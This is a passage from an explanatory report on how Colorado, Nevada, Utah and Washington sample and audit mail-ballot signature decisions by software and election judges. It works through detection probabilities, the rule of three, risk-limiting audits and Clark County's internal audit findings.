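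In a September 2025 draft, the Colorado Secretary of State proposed a heavier requirement than the final rule, with a daily review of 3% of the decisions by each judge or team, or five decisions, whichever was greater. A judge who made 400 decisions a day for ten days would have had 120 reviewed, compared with 50 under the final rule. A judge who made 50 a day over the same period would have had 50 reviewed, compared with ten.

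The Colorado Department of State announced in August 2025 that it wanted to improve the auditing of signature judges. Its final statement of reasons says only that the amendments "update the process" and doesn't explain why the department abandoned the larger sample. The final rule prevents clerks from doing only a token check, but it may not increase checking everywhere, since some clerks may already have been reviewing more than 2% under the old daily requirement.

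The rule took effect 20 days after its publication in the Colorado Register, so it cannot have applied before 11 January 2026. The 2026 elections are the first it covers.

The December amendments also aimed to give the software and the judges better signatures to compare. Every August, the department must now send each clerk a list of active voters who are 25 or younger or who have fewer than two reference signatures. The list excludes voters with an accepted signature from an election in the previous three months. Clerks have until 15 September to ask everyone on the list for another signature, by post and, where possible, by email and text. Previously, clerks made a similar request only before general elections, and only to voters with fewer than two signatures on file.

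Counties must also scan signatures from accepted envelopes into SCORE within 45 days of election day, instead of 120, and can no longer apply for a waiver. Newer reference signatures should help judges recognize a bad approval. But counties will also have less time to discover a forged signature before adding it to the voter's record.

### Telling the two 2% rules apart

The old 2% rule covered decisions by software, and the new one covers decisions by people. They also differ in most other respects:

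| | Software approvals, old rule | Software approvals, 2021 rule | Human decisions, 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum sample | 2% of each day's approvals | 5% of each day's approvals | 2% or 50 decisions per judge or team over the election, whichever is less |
| Reviewers | Two judges from different parties | Two judges from different parties | One or two trained people, never checking their own work |
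| Time limit for review | None | None | Same or next business day |
| What counts as failure | Undefined | Both judges would refuse an approved signature | Clerk finds that a judge or team is applying the procedures incorrectly |
| Result | County stops using the software | County stops using the software | Clerk retrains or removes the judge or team |

If a county receives 100,000 envelopes and its software approves 30,000, judges must re-examine at least 1,500 of those approvals, or 5%. If 20 judges share the other 70,000 equally, each makes 3,500 decisions, and the county must check 50 for each judge. Those 1,000 checks cover about 1.4% of the judges' decisions rather than 2%, leaving aside any second reviews by bipartisan teams.

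The human sample also covers more kinds of mistake because it is drawn from all of a judge's decisions, both acceptances and rejections. The software sample contains only approvals.

The rule is much stricter for software than for judges. The software must stop after one approval that both reviewers would reject, whereas a judge who makes a mistake can keep working if the clerk is satisfied that the judge understands the procedures. The difference is partly justified, because a county can retrain one judge while the others keep working, but a fault in the software could affect every envelope it processes. However, the rule makes no allowance for the fact that a single bad approval may be an isolated error.

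In 2017 and 2020, the software sample was in Rule 7.8.11 and the check on judges was in Rule 7.8.8. The 2021 amendments renumbered these as 7.7.11 and 7.7.8. Rule 7.8 now covers the centers where people vote in person, so a reader who looks up an old citation in the current rules will find the wrong rule.

The January 2024 rules still had the 5% sample for software, and the December 2025 amendments did not change it. But the state revises its election rules often, so anyone planning an audit should check the current text of both rules before drawing a sample.

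## How many errors a random sample finds

Colorado gave no reason for raising its sample of software approvals from 2% to 5%, but the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a county's software approves 20,000 signatures in one day, and 40 of these are wrong approvals, meaning that somebody other than the voter signed. Election judges then review a random sample of the 20,000. Assume for now that they recognize every wrong approval they see.

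Each wrong approval has a 95% chance of being left out of a 5% sample. The chance that all 40 are left out is 0.95 to the 40th power, or about 13%, so the county has an 87% chance of finding at least one. Under the old 2% rule, it would have had a 55% chance.

In general, if an office samples a fraction f of its approvals and k of the approvals are wrong, its chance of finding at least one (the detection probability) is about

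1 − (1 − f)^k

This is an approximation, because once one wrong approval is left out of the sample, the others are very slightly more likely to be in it. In the invented county, the exact answer differs by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

An office that knows the number of signatures it will review, rather than the share, can use another version of the formula. *Checking election outcome accuracy* (2009), a paper on audits of vote counts, derives it as 1 − (1 − c)^S, where c is the share of items that are wrong and S is the number in the sample. In the invented county, c is 0.2% and S is 1,000, which gives a little over 86%. The result is slightly lower because this version assumes that the auditor puts each item back before drawing the next, and so may draw the same item more than once.

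The larger sample helps most when there are a few dozen wrong approvals. If there were only five, the chance of finding at least one would rise from 10% to 23%, so the county would probably still miss them all. If there were 200, the 2% sample would already have a 98% chance.

Drawing a new sample every day doesn't change the overall chance of finding a wrong approval. If the software made the 40 wrong approvals over ten days, four a day, a 5% sample would have a 19% chance of finding at least one each day and the same 87% chance over the whole period. But the county might not find the first one until the second week.

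### When reviewers miss forgeries

Real judges will accept some of the forgeries they see. If they recognize only a share s of them, a wrong approval has to enter the sample and then be one that the judges recognize. The chance of both is f times s, so the detection probability falls to about

1 − (1 − fs)^k

Assuming that s is one half is not especially pessimistic for Colorado, where both judges must spot a forgery for it to count.

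| Sample of 20,000 approvals | Signatures reviewed | Chance of finding at least one of 40 | Same chance if reviewers recognize half | Wrong approvals needed for a 95% chance, with perfect reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 33% | 18% | 299 |
| 2% | 400 | 55% | 33% | 149 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 87% | 64% | 59 |

Because the formula multiplies f by s, halving the share of forgeries that reviewers recognize lowers the chance of finding an error as much as halving the sample does. A 2% sample checked by reviewers who recognize half the forgeries is no better than a 1% sample checked by reviewers who recognize them all. If reviewers recognize only half, there would have to be 119 wrong approvals, rather than 59, for a 5% sample to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

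Reviewers also make the opposite mistake and refuse signatures that the voter really wrote. Suppose two judges together wrongly refuse one genuine signature in every 1,000. A 2% sample from the invented county would then have a 33% chance of producing at least one such false alarm, and a 5% sample would have a 63% chance. In Colorado a single false alarm stops the software, so a larger sample is more likely to stop good software as well as bad.

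Nobody has published a false alarm rate for Colorado's software audits. The county clerks' 2022 pilot audit covered human decisions. In about one review in 400, auditors rejected a signature that judges had accepted, though the judges may have been wrong in some of those cases.

### What a clean sample proves

Most audits probably find no errors. That result only rules out error rates above a certain level, which depends on how many signatures the judges reviewed.

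If the error rate is p, the chance that n reviewed signatures contain no errors is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to about 5% when p is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a review of 150 approvals finds no errors, the rate could still be about 2%, because at that rate a sample of 150 would be clean about one time in 20.

The error rate may well be zero, and this result doesn't mean it is likely to be 2%. But 150 approvals without an error aren't enough evidence for a clerk to announce that the software makes no mistakes.

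Colorado's test at the start of an election often gives weaker assurance than this, because reviewers may see far fewer than 150 approvals. After 45 clean approvals the error rate could still be more than 6%, and after ten it could be 26%. (The rule of three gives 30%, since it overstates the limit when samples are very small.)

In the invented county, a 5% sample covers 1,000 of the 20,000 approvals. If reviewers find no errors in the sample, the overall error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 60 wrong approvals. The software actually made 40, well below that limit. If reviewers recognize only half of the wrong approvals they see, the limit doubles to about 120.

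Clean results from Utah need the same caution. The state requires counties to audit 1% of all signatures, whether software or people checked them first. Cann, Monson and Murray (2023), in *Election Audits and Election Security*, a report for Utah's lieutenant governor, found that the clerks they interviewed had seen "few, if any" errors in these audits. A county that found no errors in a 1% sample could still have had almost 300 in the whole election, even if its reviewers made no mistakes. In a county with 100,000 signatures, that would be a low error rate, 0.3%. The clerks' experience is decent evidence against widespread failure, but it is little help in judging whether a few dozen bad signatures got through.

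### Why small counties learn less

If a sample of a fixed percentage contains no wrong approvals, it rules out roughly the same number of them in any county. At 5%, that number is a little under 60, which is a much larger share of all approvals in a small county than in a large one.

| Approvals in the county | 5% sample | Most wrong approvals a clean sample leaves possible | As a share of approvals | Chance of finding at least one if 1% are wrong |
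|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 54 | 14% | 19% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 57 | 2.9% | 64% |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 58 | 0.3% | Over 99% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 58 | 0.06% | Over 99% |

(These figures assume perfect reviewers and the same 95% standard as the rule of three.)

Suppose the software wrongly approves 1% of signatures in every county. The county with 20,000 approvals is almost certain to find errors. The county with 400 has four wrong approvals, reviews only 20 signatures and will probably find none of the four. Its clerk could go several elections without finding an error in software that a larger county would have stopped using on the first day.

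Two small counties that use the same program could pool their results, although differences in their thresholds, scanners and reference signatures would make the combined figure harder to interpret. The Colorado Secretary of State is better placed to do this than a county clerk, because every county already reports its audited ballots to that office. If ten counties each reviewed 100 approvals and found no errors, their combined sample of 1,000 would be as informative as the invented county's.

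Reviewing the same number of signatures in every county would measure each county's error rate about equally well. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error when 1% of approvals are wrong, an office needs to review just under 300 signatures, whether it has 20,000 approvals or 100,000. That is 1.5% of the total for the county with 20,000. The county with 400 would need to review 211, more than half of its approvals, but at 30 seconds each this would take one person less than two hours. It could reasonably check all 400, which would take another hour and a half.

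The error rate may not be the right measure for every election office, though. Elections are decided by numbers of votes, and a fixed-percentage sample has about the same chance of finding a given number of wrong approvals whatever the county's size. But very few votes can decide a small county's local races. Fifty wrong approvals would matter much more in a county commissioner race with a few hundred voters than in a statewide race.

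Other election rules deal with this by combining a percentage with a minimum number. When Colorado checks the signatures on a petition for a new law, it must examine at least 5% of them and no fewer than 4,000, according to the statute reproduced by FindLaw. That minimum would be far too high for a ballot audit in a small county, but Colorado's rule for software approvals sets only a percentage.

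Utah has a smaller minimum for its audits of vote counts. The state checks 1% of a county's ballots or 1,000, whichever is fewer, and recently added a minimum of 50 because 1% came to fewer than ten ballots in some of the smallest counties. By the rule of three, if an audit of 50 ballots finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. That is a loose check, but far better than one based on ten ballots.

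Utah counties flag 1% of each batch of ballots for the signature audit, so when batches are small, the number of signatures checked depends heavily on rounding. Cann and colleagues found that the largest counties aim for batches of about 200 or 250, while the smallest use batches of 20 to 25. One percent is two or three signatures in a large batch but at most a quarter of a signature in a small one. A small county that always rounded up would check at least 4% of its signatures, and one that always rounded down would check none.

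### Finding one error is not finding them all

The 87% detection probability is the chance of catching at least one error, not the share of errors caught. On average, a 5% sample from the invented county includes two of the 40 wrong approvals. If the judges recognize both and the county pulls those two envelopes in time, the other 38 ballots are still counted. If reviewers recognize only half of the wrong approvals they see, the audit finds one on average and misses 39.

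Stopping the software prevents further wrong approvals, but to find the ones it has already made, somebody has to review the approvals that the sample left out. Reviewing them in order of the software's scores may be quicker than reviewing them all.

The county can at least use its sample to estimate the total number of errors. Two errors in a 5% sample suggest about 40 in total, but that estimate is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval of five to about 145. One error in the sample would suggest 20, with an interval of one to about 110.

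This makes it hard to tell from one error whether it is an isolated mistake or a sign of a serious fault. The clerk knows that the software makes errors but has little idea how often. Checking another 1,000 signatures would considerably narrow the range of plausible error rates.

### Colorado's cap on checks of human decisions

The Colorado Secretary of State's 2% rule for checking people's decisions, by contrast, caps the required sample at 50 for any judge or team that makes more than 2,500 decisions in an election.

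Above the cap, the sample contains 50 decisions however many the judge makes, so the chance of noticing a judge with a given error rate stays the same. A sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one error if the judge gets 5% of decisions wrong, and a 40% chance if the judge gets 1% wrong.

| Decisions reviewed | Chance of at least one error if 5% are wrong | Chance if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
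| 10 (a judge who made 500 decisions) | 40% | 10% |
| 50 (a judge who made 2,500 or more) | 92% | 40% |
| 120 (a judge who made 4,000, under the September 2025 draft) | Over 99% | 70% |

These figures again assume perfect reviewers. If they recognized only half the errors, a sample of 50 would have a 72% chance of exposing the worse judge and a 22% chance of exposing the better one.

The last row of the table shows the larger sample that the Colorado Secretary of State proposed and then dropped. For a judge who made 400 decisions a day for ten days, the chance of noticing a 1% error rate is 40% under the final rule, compared with 70% under the proposal.

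A judge who makes 10,000 decisions with a 1% error rate gets 100 of them wrong. The judge could have sent valid ballots for a second opinion or let bad ones through. An audit of that judge would have a 60% chance of finding none of these errors.

The small samples also make it hard to compare judges. If 20 judges each got 1% of their decisions wrong, audits of 50 decisions per judge would find no errors for about 12 of them, one error for six, and two or more for two. A clerk might retrain the two with the most errors and congratulate the 12 with none, although all 20 are equally accurate. To judge the county's overall standard, the clerk should add the results together, because ten errors in 1,000 decisions is much better evidence than any one judge's record.

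Checking 50 decisions per judge is enough to find a judge who has badly misunderstood the instructions, but not one who is merely careless. Because the county must do its checks promptly, it would probably find such a misunderstanding within a day or two.

### How Colorado sizes its audits of vote counts

Colorado uses a more statistical method to check whether machines counted the votes correctly. The legislature decided in 2009 to move to risk-limiting audits, and counties have carried them out since 2017. The number of ballots checked depends on how close the race was and how much risk of missing a wrong result the state will accept, rather than on a fixed percentage.

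A risk-limiting audit starts with a random sample of paper ballots. Officials compare each one with the machine's record of it. If the sample gives strong enough evidence that the reported winner really won, they stop. Otherwise they draw more ballots until the evidence is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. Verified Voting's *Colorado Audit Laws* describes this procedure and the legislature's reasoning that such audits use few resources in lopsided races and more in close ones.

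The accepted risk is called the risk limit. *SOBA* (2011), a paper on auditing individual ballots, defines it as 100% minus the minimum chance that the audit corrects a wrong outcome. Colorado had a 3% limit in 2023, according to Cann and colleagues, who found no state with a stricter one. This limit is not the chance that the reported winner is wrong, but the maximum chance that the audit fails to correct the outcome if the reported winner is wrong.

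Under the detection formula, a smaller margin requires a larger sample. Suppose 100,000 people vote and the winner leads by 10,000. Misreading one ballot can change the lead by at most two votes, because it can take a vote from one candidate and give it to the other. If the apparent winner really lost or tied, at least 5,000 ballots, or 5%, must have been misread. A sample of 69 ballots has a 97% chance of including at least one of them. If the lead is only 1,000, as few as 500 misread ballots could have changed the result, and the sample needs 700 ballots for the same chance of including one.

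*Conservative statistical post-election audits* (2008) says earlier work had concentrated on how large a sample will probably include at least one error if there is enough error to change the outcome. By then, New Jersey had applied this idea in a bill requiring audits with "at least 99% statistical power", while Massachusetts was considering auditing a flat 5% of precincts.

A real risk-limiting audit is more complicated than the example because officials have to decide what to do when they find a discrepancy. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) notes that almost any reasonably large audit of hand-marked ballots will find one, since people and machines sometimes read a stray mark differently. If a single discrepancy required a full hand count, officials would routinely do full counts. Risk-limiting methods let them weigh the discrepancies and stop the audit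 if the evidence for the winner is still strong.

Colorado's audit of signature software has no such tolerance, however large the sample and however good the rest of it.

A risk-limiting audit can't replace a signature audit. As *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) explains, it only verifies that the reported winners match the winners according to the paper ballots. A ballot from an envelope with a forged signature looks like any other once it is out of the envelope, so the machine and the auditors will both count it the same way.

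The state couldn't simply apply risk-limiting audits to signatures. When judges audit the day's approvals, nobody yet knows how close any race will be. Risk-limiting audits also depend on a full hand count as the final remedy. A full review of envelopes after election day could reveal how many approvals were bad, but by then staff will have separated the ballots from the envelopes and could not tell which votes to remove. Two competent judges may also disagree about a signature, whereas a person can usually read a vote on a paper ballot with confidence.

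These are good reasons not to base a signature sample on the margin, but they don't justify a flat percentage, which has well-known weaknesses in vote counts too. The objection is that it checks more than necessary in lopsided races and too little in close ones. *Percentage-Based versus Statistical-Power-Based Vote Tabulation Audits* (McCarthy, Stanislevic and colleagues, 2008) compared the two approaches. The MIT Election Lab (2023) found that there had been almost no research on traditional fixed-percentage audits of vote counts, and that state laws did not seem to rest on "rigorously defended criteria".

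The signature rule's 5% figure may have followed other Colorado rules. Five percent also appears in the petition law, and counties that can't perform a risk-limiting audit must instead check at least 5% of their voting devices, unless they count ballots centrally.

### Choosing a signature sample statistically

No one seems to have published a proposal for using statistics to choose the size of Colorado's software audit, or of any other regular audit of software-approved ballot signatures. Writing one would not be difficult. The office would have to decide how many wrong approvals it wants to be able to notice and how sure it wants to be of noticing them, and estimate what share of wrong approvals its reviewers are likely to recognize.

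For the invented county, a 95% chance of finding at least one of 40 wrong approvals requires a sample of about 7%, or 1,443 signatures, if reviewers recognize every wrong approval they see. One person could compare that many in 12 hours, so a pair of judges would use 24 hours of staff time. If reviewers recognize only half of the wrong approvals they see, the sample has to double to about 2,900. With only ten wrong approvals, even perfect reviewers would have to check more than a quarter of the 20,000 approved signatures for the same chance of finding one. Random sampling takes a lot of staff time when errors are this rare, and at some point it makes more sense to check every approval or concentrate on those with low scores.

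The nearest real example is a one-off audit in Cobb County, Georgia, after the 2020 presidential election. It checked signatures that county staff had accepted. The Georgia Secretary of State's *3rd Strike Against Voter Fraud Claims Means They're Out* says the organizers chose the sample size to meet a "99% confidence threshold". Law enforcement officers reviewed 15,118 of 150,431 envelopes, about 10%, and found two that the county should have sent for cure. One voter's spouse had signed by mistake, and the other voter had signed in the wrong place.

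A confidence level means little without the number or rate of errors it refers to, and the announcement gives neither. If the officers had drawn individual envelopes at random, a 10% sample would have had a 99% chance of including at least one of 44 bad envelopes, but only a 41% chance of including at least one of five. The finding of "no fraudulent absentee ballots" is therefore strong evidence against large-scale fraud in Cobb County, but it cannot show that there was none.

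The officers also sampled whole boxes instead of individual envelopes. They took everything in 30 randomly selected boxes, plus one box of ballots that voters had received electronically. This is easier, but the simple formula works only if errors are spread evenly among the boxes. If one careless worker had filled a single box with bad approvals, the officers would have had about a one in ten chance of selecting it, however many errors it contained. Software errors can cluster too, since a dirty camera lens might spoil only one hour's scans, so a county that audits software should draw signatures individually.

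When officers in Cobb's audit were unsure, they could look for more documents or contact the voter, which reviewers in daily audits usually can't do. They passed 396 envelopes to investigators, who accepted 386 and had the other ten voters interviewed. This made the reviewers much better at deciding doubtful cases, but it could not help with forgeries that raised no doubts.

Colorado's older law on vote-count audits is a model for a more flexible signature rule. Colorado Revised Statutes' *Section 1-7-514. Random audit* (2020) required counties to check 5% of their voting devices unless the secretary of state approved an alternative based on "a proven statistical sampling plan" that would achieve more confidence. A similar clause in the signature rule would let a small county review a fixed number of approvals instead of 5%, and let a large county move some of its effort to the approvals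 most likely to be wrong.

Utah's Office of the Legislative Auditor General has similarly recommended that the lieutenant governor's office calculate an error rate for signature checks on candidate petitions and take it into account when deciding how many signatures are enough. The recommendation doesn't cover ballots, which have no surplus signatures to make up for errors.

Federal guidance may eventually help. In early 2026 the Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that advises election offices, published draft national standards for election audits, which it calls voluntary and "principle-based" (*Request for Comment*, 2026). The draft includes eligibility audits, which verify that the counted ballots were legally cast (Election Assistance Commission, 2026). An audit of signature approvals would fit that description. America First Legal (2026), a conservative legal group, called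 the draft's list of audit types a useful foundation for further guidance. Copswiki's *Comment on Election Audit Standards* (2026) objected that the draft does not define "measurable procedures" or criteria for whether an office has met the standards, and asked the commission to prepare accompanying technical standards.

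## Sampling rules in other states and counties

Nevada has a rule much like Colorado's. Every day, election workers must re-examine a random 1% of the software's approvals, compared with 5% in Colorado, and a single bad approval stops the machine. Utah also samples 1%, but from human decisions as well as software approvals. Washington lets software approve signatures too, but its statewide check covers only signatures that people have rejected.

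This section is not a complete national list of rules, because Oregon, California, Florida and Hawaii also compare signatures on mail ballots, each under its own law.

### Nevada's daily 1%

The Nevada legislature created its audit requirement in 2021, the year after the Trump campaign sued over Clark County's software. A clerk who uses a device to verify signatures must test it before the election, audit it every day while processing ballots, and prepare an audit report, according to a summary by the Nevada Legislature (2021).

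The Nevada Revised Statutes (2022) require the daily audit to cover "at least 1 percent of the signatures verified each day". Another section, *City clerk to test accuracy of electronic devices*, gives city clerks the same duty in city elections. The clerk appoints election board officers, who can't all belong to the same party, to review the signatures by hand.

The test before the election must ensure that the software uses the same standards as a person would. The statute doesn't set the number of envelopes to test. Colorado uses the first envelopes from the election itself, but a clerk won't have those in time for this test. The clerk could instead use envelopes from earlier elections and add known forgeries.

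The Nevada Administrative Code (2026), as revised on 28 June 2026, sets out the daily procedure:

- The clerk selects a random 1% of the mail ballots that arrived before 3 p.m., from the previous 24 hours, and whose signatures the software verified.
- A bipartisan team reviews those signatures under the ordinary procedure for mail ballots.
- The team signs and dates a report, which goes into the county clerk's vault.
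- If the team rejects a signature that the software verified, the software fails. The clerk must stop using it immediately, notify the secretary of state in writing within 48 hours, and work with that office to find and fix the problem.

The code lists no amendment to this procedure since it took effect on 28 February 2022. Unless the state made a late change, the same procedure applied in November 2026.

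Nevada's 1% minimum is in the statute, so the secretary of state can't lower it by changing a rule, as Colorado's secretary of state can. The statute also makes the review part of each daily audit, so Nevada counties have less freedom to delay it than Colorado counties do.

### Smaller samples and stricter reviewers

The smaller sample reduces the chance of finding an error. In the hypothetical county with 40 wrong approvals among 20,000, Nevada's sample would have a 33% chance of including at least one, compared with 87% for Colorado's.

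Nevada's reviewers may be stricter, which would narrow the gap. In 2021, the Nevada Legislature described the law as letting voters cure a signature when there was "a reasonable question of fact" about it. A Nevada reviewer applying that wording could refuse a signature that seems only 60% likely to be the voter's, while a Colorado judge would have to accept it.

Stricter review alone probably wouldn't make up the difference, though. Even if Nevada's reviewers caught every wrong approval in their sample, Colorado's reviewers would have to miss four out of five in theirs before Colorado's audit was no better than Nevada's.

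The software fails if "the team" rejects a signature, but the regulation doesn't specify how many members must agree. One Nevada county could count a single member's objection, while another could require everyone to agree, as Colorado does. The two counties could then report different failure rates for the same program.

### The sample on a busy day

Clark County was still using software to approve signatures in 2026, when officials showed reporters the process before the June primary. According to *Clark County registrar* (2026), a report by the Las Vegas television station KTNV, the county scans each envelope and sends the ballot on for counting if the signature matches. A team of two people from different parties examines the rest.

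In November, the county received about 78,000 mail ballots on election day alone, according to KTNV's *Clark County processing thousands of mail ballots* (2026). If the software approved 20% to 25% of them, the range the county gave in an earlier election, it would have approved 15,600 to 19,500 signatures, and the 1% sample would have contained 156 to 195.

At 30 seconds per signature, a team could review that sample in less than two hours. A 5% sample would take the same team from six and a half to just over eight hours, on one of the busiest days of the year. A clerk might therefore prefer the smaller percentage, although the county could also appoint more teams.

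As with a clean 1% sample in Utah, finding no errors would still leave room for about 300 wrong approvals among that day's ballots.

The regulation seems to define each day's sample by when ballots arrive, while the statute refers to signatures "verified each day". The two samples will usually be nearly the same, but a backlog can make them differ. On the Wednesday after the November election, for example, Clark County was still processing roughly 60,000 of Tuesday's ballots.

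Suppose an envelope arrives at 2 p.m. on Tuesday and the software approves it at 4 p.m. on Wednesday. It can't be in Tuesday's sample, because the software hasn't approved it yet. By Thursday's cutoff, it no longer counts as a ballot from the previous 24 hours. On a strict reading of the regulation, it could never be selected.

A clerk can avoid the problem by sampling from the software's list of approvals for that day, regardless of when the envelopes arrived. This would satisfy the statute, which takes priority over the regulation, and give every approval the same chance of review.

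### An audit of Clark County's audits

Clark County's audit department is separate from the election department and reports to the county manager. In July 2023 it checked the county's handling of mail ballots, including the daily audits of the signature software.

The election department had been doing the audits and listing the signatures it reviewed. But it had not separately recorded how many signatures the software approved, so nobody could confirm that the sample reached 1%. For example, 150 signatures would be 1% of the approvals on a day with 15,000, but less than 1% on a day with 20,000.

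The auditors rated this a low risk, a category they typically use for departures from good business practice. That seems slightly lenient, since without the total the county could not show that it was meeting a minimum set by state law. But the auditors did find that reviews were taking place, and a missing total doesn't mean that a sample was too small.

The Clark County Audit Department returned to the subject in *The Election Department Fully Resolved Most Findings* (2026), which covers the 2024 general election. The auditors chose 18 dates between 19 October and 29 November 2024 and checked whether the Election Department had recorded the total number of signatures the machine matched and reviewed at least 1% of them. Each daily report now shows at the top how many signatures the machine matched and how many were selected for review.

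With the totals available, the auditors found that the program that selected the sample did not always round up. Slides that the Clark County Audit Department prepared for its audit committee say this left some samples below 1%. After the auditors pointed this out, the election department changed the program to always round up.

The shortfall was probably tiny. If the software approved 15,050 signatures, 1% would be 150.5, and a program that rounded down would select 150, one too few. Rounding matters more on days when the software approves few signatures. With 80 approvals, 1% is less than one signature, so the program would select none.

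The auditors judged the correction from a test report and a screenshot of the program's code, not from its performance in an election, which is reasonable for such a simple change. Anyone repeating the check after November 2026 could confirm the correction by dividing the two numbers at the top of each daily report.

The follow-up is evidence that Clark County takes the sample and that someone outside the election department checks its size. It contains no evidence about the software's accuracy, because the auditors did not publish how many signatures the teams reviewed over the election or how many they refused. A county could pass the same follow-up whether its reviewers had found no bad approvals or 20.

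### Where Nevada's results go

Each signed report stays in the county clerk's vault, and the regulation doesn't require the county to publish it or send a copy to the state. The secretary of state must be told within 48 hours if the software fails an audit, but need not be told if it passes.

This leaves the state without the number of reviews, which it needs to calculate an error rate. If three counties reported one failure each, the secretary of state would know that reviewers had refused at least three approved signatures, but not whether those three came from 500 reviews or 5,000, a tenfold difference in the error rate. Calculating a statewide rate might require asking as many as 17 local election offices for their reports.

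Colorado collects more information because every county reports its audited ballots to the secretary of state, but that doesn't mean the results are published.

Clark County's software may have approved roughly 117,000 signatures in 2020, so a 1% sample would contain about 1,170. If the review teams wrongly refused one genuine signature in every 1,000, there would be a 69% chance of at least one false alarm over the election, even if the software made no mistakes.

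So if a county of that size recorded no failures over several elections, its teams must very rarely refuse genuine signatures. They may be accurate, or they may tend to agree with the machine's decisions, in which case the clean results would be much weaker evidence that the software is accurate.

A Nevada regulation requires clerks to tell the secretary of state whether they have accepted each voter's signature. They must do this at least once each business day from 15 days before an election until seven days after it, but they don't have to report whether software or a person accepted the signature. Adding that detail would let the state count software approvals in every county and would help settle complaints like Jill Stokke's in 2020.

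The day after the November 2026 election, Clark County officials announced that nearly 4,800 voters needed to resolve signature problems by the following Monday. That figure counts only voters whose envelopes had failed the county's checks, so it doesn't measure how many bad signatures passed.

Clark County could publish a comparable figure for approvals with little extra work. Its daily reports already include the number of approvals and the number selected. If they also included how many of those selected the team rejected, anyone could calculate the error rate and estimate its uncertainty.

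### Nevada's checks on people and equipment

A separate Nevada regulation requires the county clerk to carry out "periodic audits" of each employee whose regular duties include checking ballot signatures. If an employee has an irregular rate of acceptance or rejection, the clerk must retrain that person or take them off signature work. The secretary of state supplies the audit form and can ask to see the results.

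The state last amended this regulation in February 2026, but it still sets no minimum sample and does not define "periodic". In that respect it resembles Colorado's old rule for auditing judges. A Nevada clerk could comply by checking each employee a few times in an election, while the software is checked every day.

The regulation also may not cover everyone who checks signatures. It applies to employees in the clerk's office who do this work regularly. If a county hires temporary workers for its two-person teams, the clerk might argue that the regulation doesn't cover some of them. In Clark County these teams decide most signatures, so excluding some of their members could matter more than the difference between a 1% and a 5% sample of software approvals.

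Nevada clerks must test the sorting and photographing equipment before using it, as in Colorado. The state also restricts access to the software. A device that verifies signatures may connect only to a closed, secure network behind a firewall, and the clerk must keep a log of who serviced it, when they accessed it and why. Clerks can't use the log to detect a wrongly approved signature, but it could help them find the cause, for example if reviewers first found errors the day after a technician worked on the device.

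### Utah's mixed sample

Cann and colleagues reported in 2023 that Utah's 1% audit covered software approvals and human decisions together. Utah changed its voter identification law in 2025, so their account may not match the procedure that counties followed in November 2026.

A mixed sample is about as good as Nevada's at finding wrong approvals by software. Suppose a Utah county receives 100,000 envelopes and its software approves 30,000. A random 1% of all envelopes contains 1,000, including about 300 software approvals. A Nevada county with the same software would also review 300. In both counties, each wrong approval has a 1% chance of selection.

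The Utah county would also review about 700 human decisions to help it find people who judge signatures too leniently or too strictly. Nevada's daily audit can't identify them.

However, the combined result can be misleading. If reviewers found three errors among the 1,000 signatures, the overall error rate would be 0.3%. But if software had approved all three, its error rate would be 1%. The county needs to record whether a person or software made each decision and calculate a separate error rate for each.

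Software approved only 300 of the 1,000 signatures in the sample, so its error rate could be as high as 1% even if the sample contains no errors.

Clark County's rounding problem could make its daily sample at most one signature too small. In Utah, where counties sample each batch of envelopes, the same mistake could make every batch's sample one signature too small.

### Washington's statewide threshold

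The 2024 text of the Washington Administrative Code lets a county use software approved by the secretary of state for the first review of a signature. If the software doesn't accept the signature, a person must examine it.

The Washington Secretary of State's *Signature Verification & Compliance Tool Training Manual* adds that software can't do the second review, and that the person who does it must not have done the first. But a software approval normally ends the process.

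Washington's acceptance-test regulation doesn't mention a threshold, but two related regulations in the Washington Administrative Code give the state some control over it. *Examination of signature verification system* requires software to have adjustable confidence levels, including a setting that accepts no signature a trained worker should refuse. *Signature verification system approval report* requires the secretary of state to publish a written report within 14 days that lists the conditions of approval, including the setting counties must use.

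A county that passed its acceptance test at 60 and later lowered the threshold to 40 would therefore violate the conditions of the state's approval, unless the state had prescribed the lower threshold. Clark County, by contrast, chose its own threshold of 40 in 2020.

The requirement for a safe setting is easy to meet by itself, because any program could meet it at a setting so strict that it approved no signatures. The important setting is the one the state prescribes.

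A prescribed setting also can't guarantee the same accuracy in every county, because the quality of scans and reference signatures varies. The state approves software for use with a particular county's election management system, which should catch some technical problems. But only checking signatures the software later approves would show how the setting performs as voters and their reference signatures change.

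### Washington checks refusals instead

Washington has a statewide random check, but it covers signatures that counties have marked as mismatched after the second review, rather than approved ones. The secretary of state chooses a date and time, then draws the sample before the county canvassing boards, which make the final decisions on disputed ballots, hold their last meetings.

Each county receives a list of the envelopes to check. Trained staff who haven't already reviewed those signatures recheck them. They log any decision they would change, give feedback to the original reviewers where needed, and send a copy of the log to the state.

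These checks protect voters whose signatures human reviewers wrongly rejected. They can't find wrongly approved signatures, because the sample includes only rejected ones. In the log, every sampled signature should have the status "signature does not match".

The manual proposes Slovin's formula, or something similar, for choosing the sample size:

n = N / (1 + Ne²)

Here N is the number of refused signatures in the state, and e is the margin of error. The manual specifies 95% confidence but no margin. With a margin of five percentage points and 20,000 refused signatures, the sample would be 392 signatures. Doubling the number of refusals would raise the sample only to 396, and it could never exceed 400.

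A sample of about 400 signatures is enough to roughly estimate how often Washington's counties wrongly reject signatures overall, but not enough to learn much about any one county. The state has 39 counties, so the average county would have about ten signatures in the sample, and some could have none.

Slovin's formula would be a poor choice for auditing software approvals. If software approved a million signatures statewide, a sample of 400 would have the same five-point margin of error. But even if the auditor found no wrong approvals in that sample, the error rate could still be 0.75%, or 7,500 wrong approvals. The formula suits estimates of common events, such as the share of voters who prefer one candidate. Wrong approvals are probably much rarer, so an auditor needs a far larger sample to find them.

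Other parts of Washington's design would work well in an audit of approvals. The state draws the sample, so a county can't influence which signatures it has to check. The state also chooses when to start, which makes the check harder to prepare for. Because the draw covers every county, the state can pool the results from small counties.

Washington could add software approvals to the same lists and hide the original decisions from reviewers, as the organizers of Colorado's 2022 pilot audit did. A county could record that software made the decision in the log's existing column for the last reviewer.

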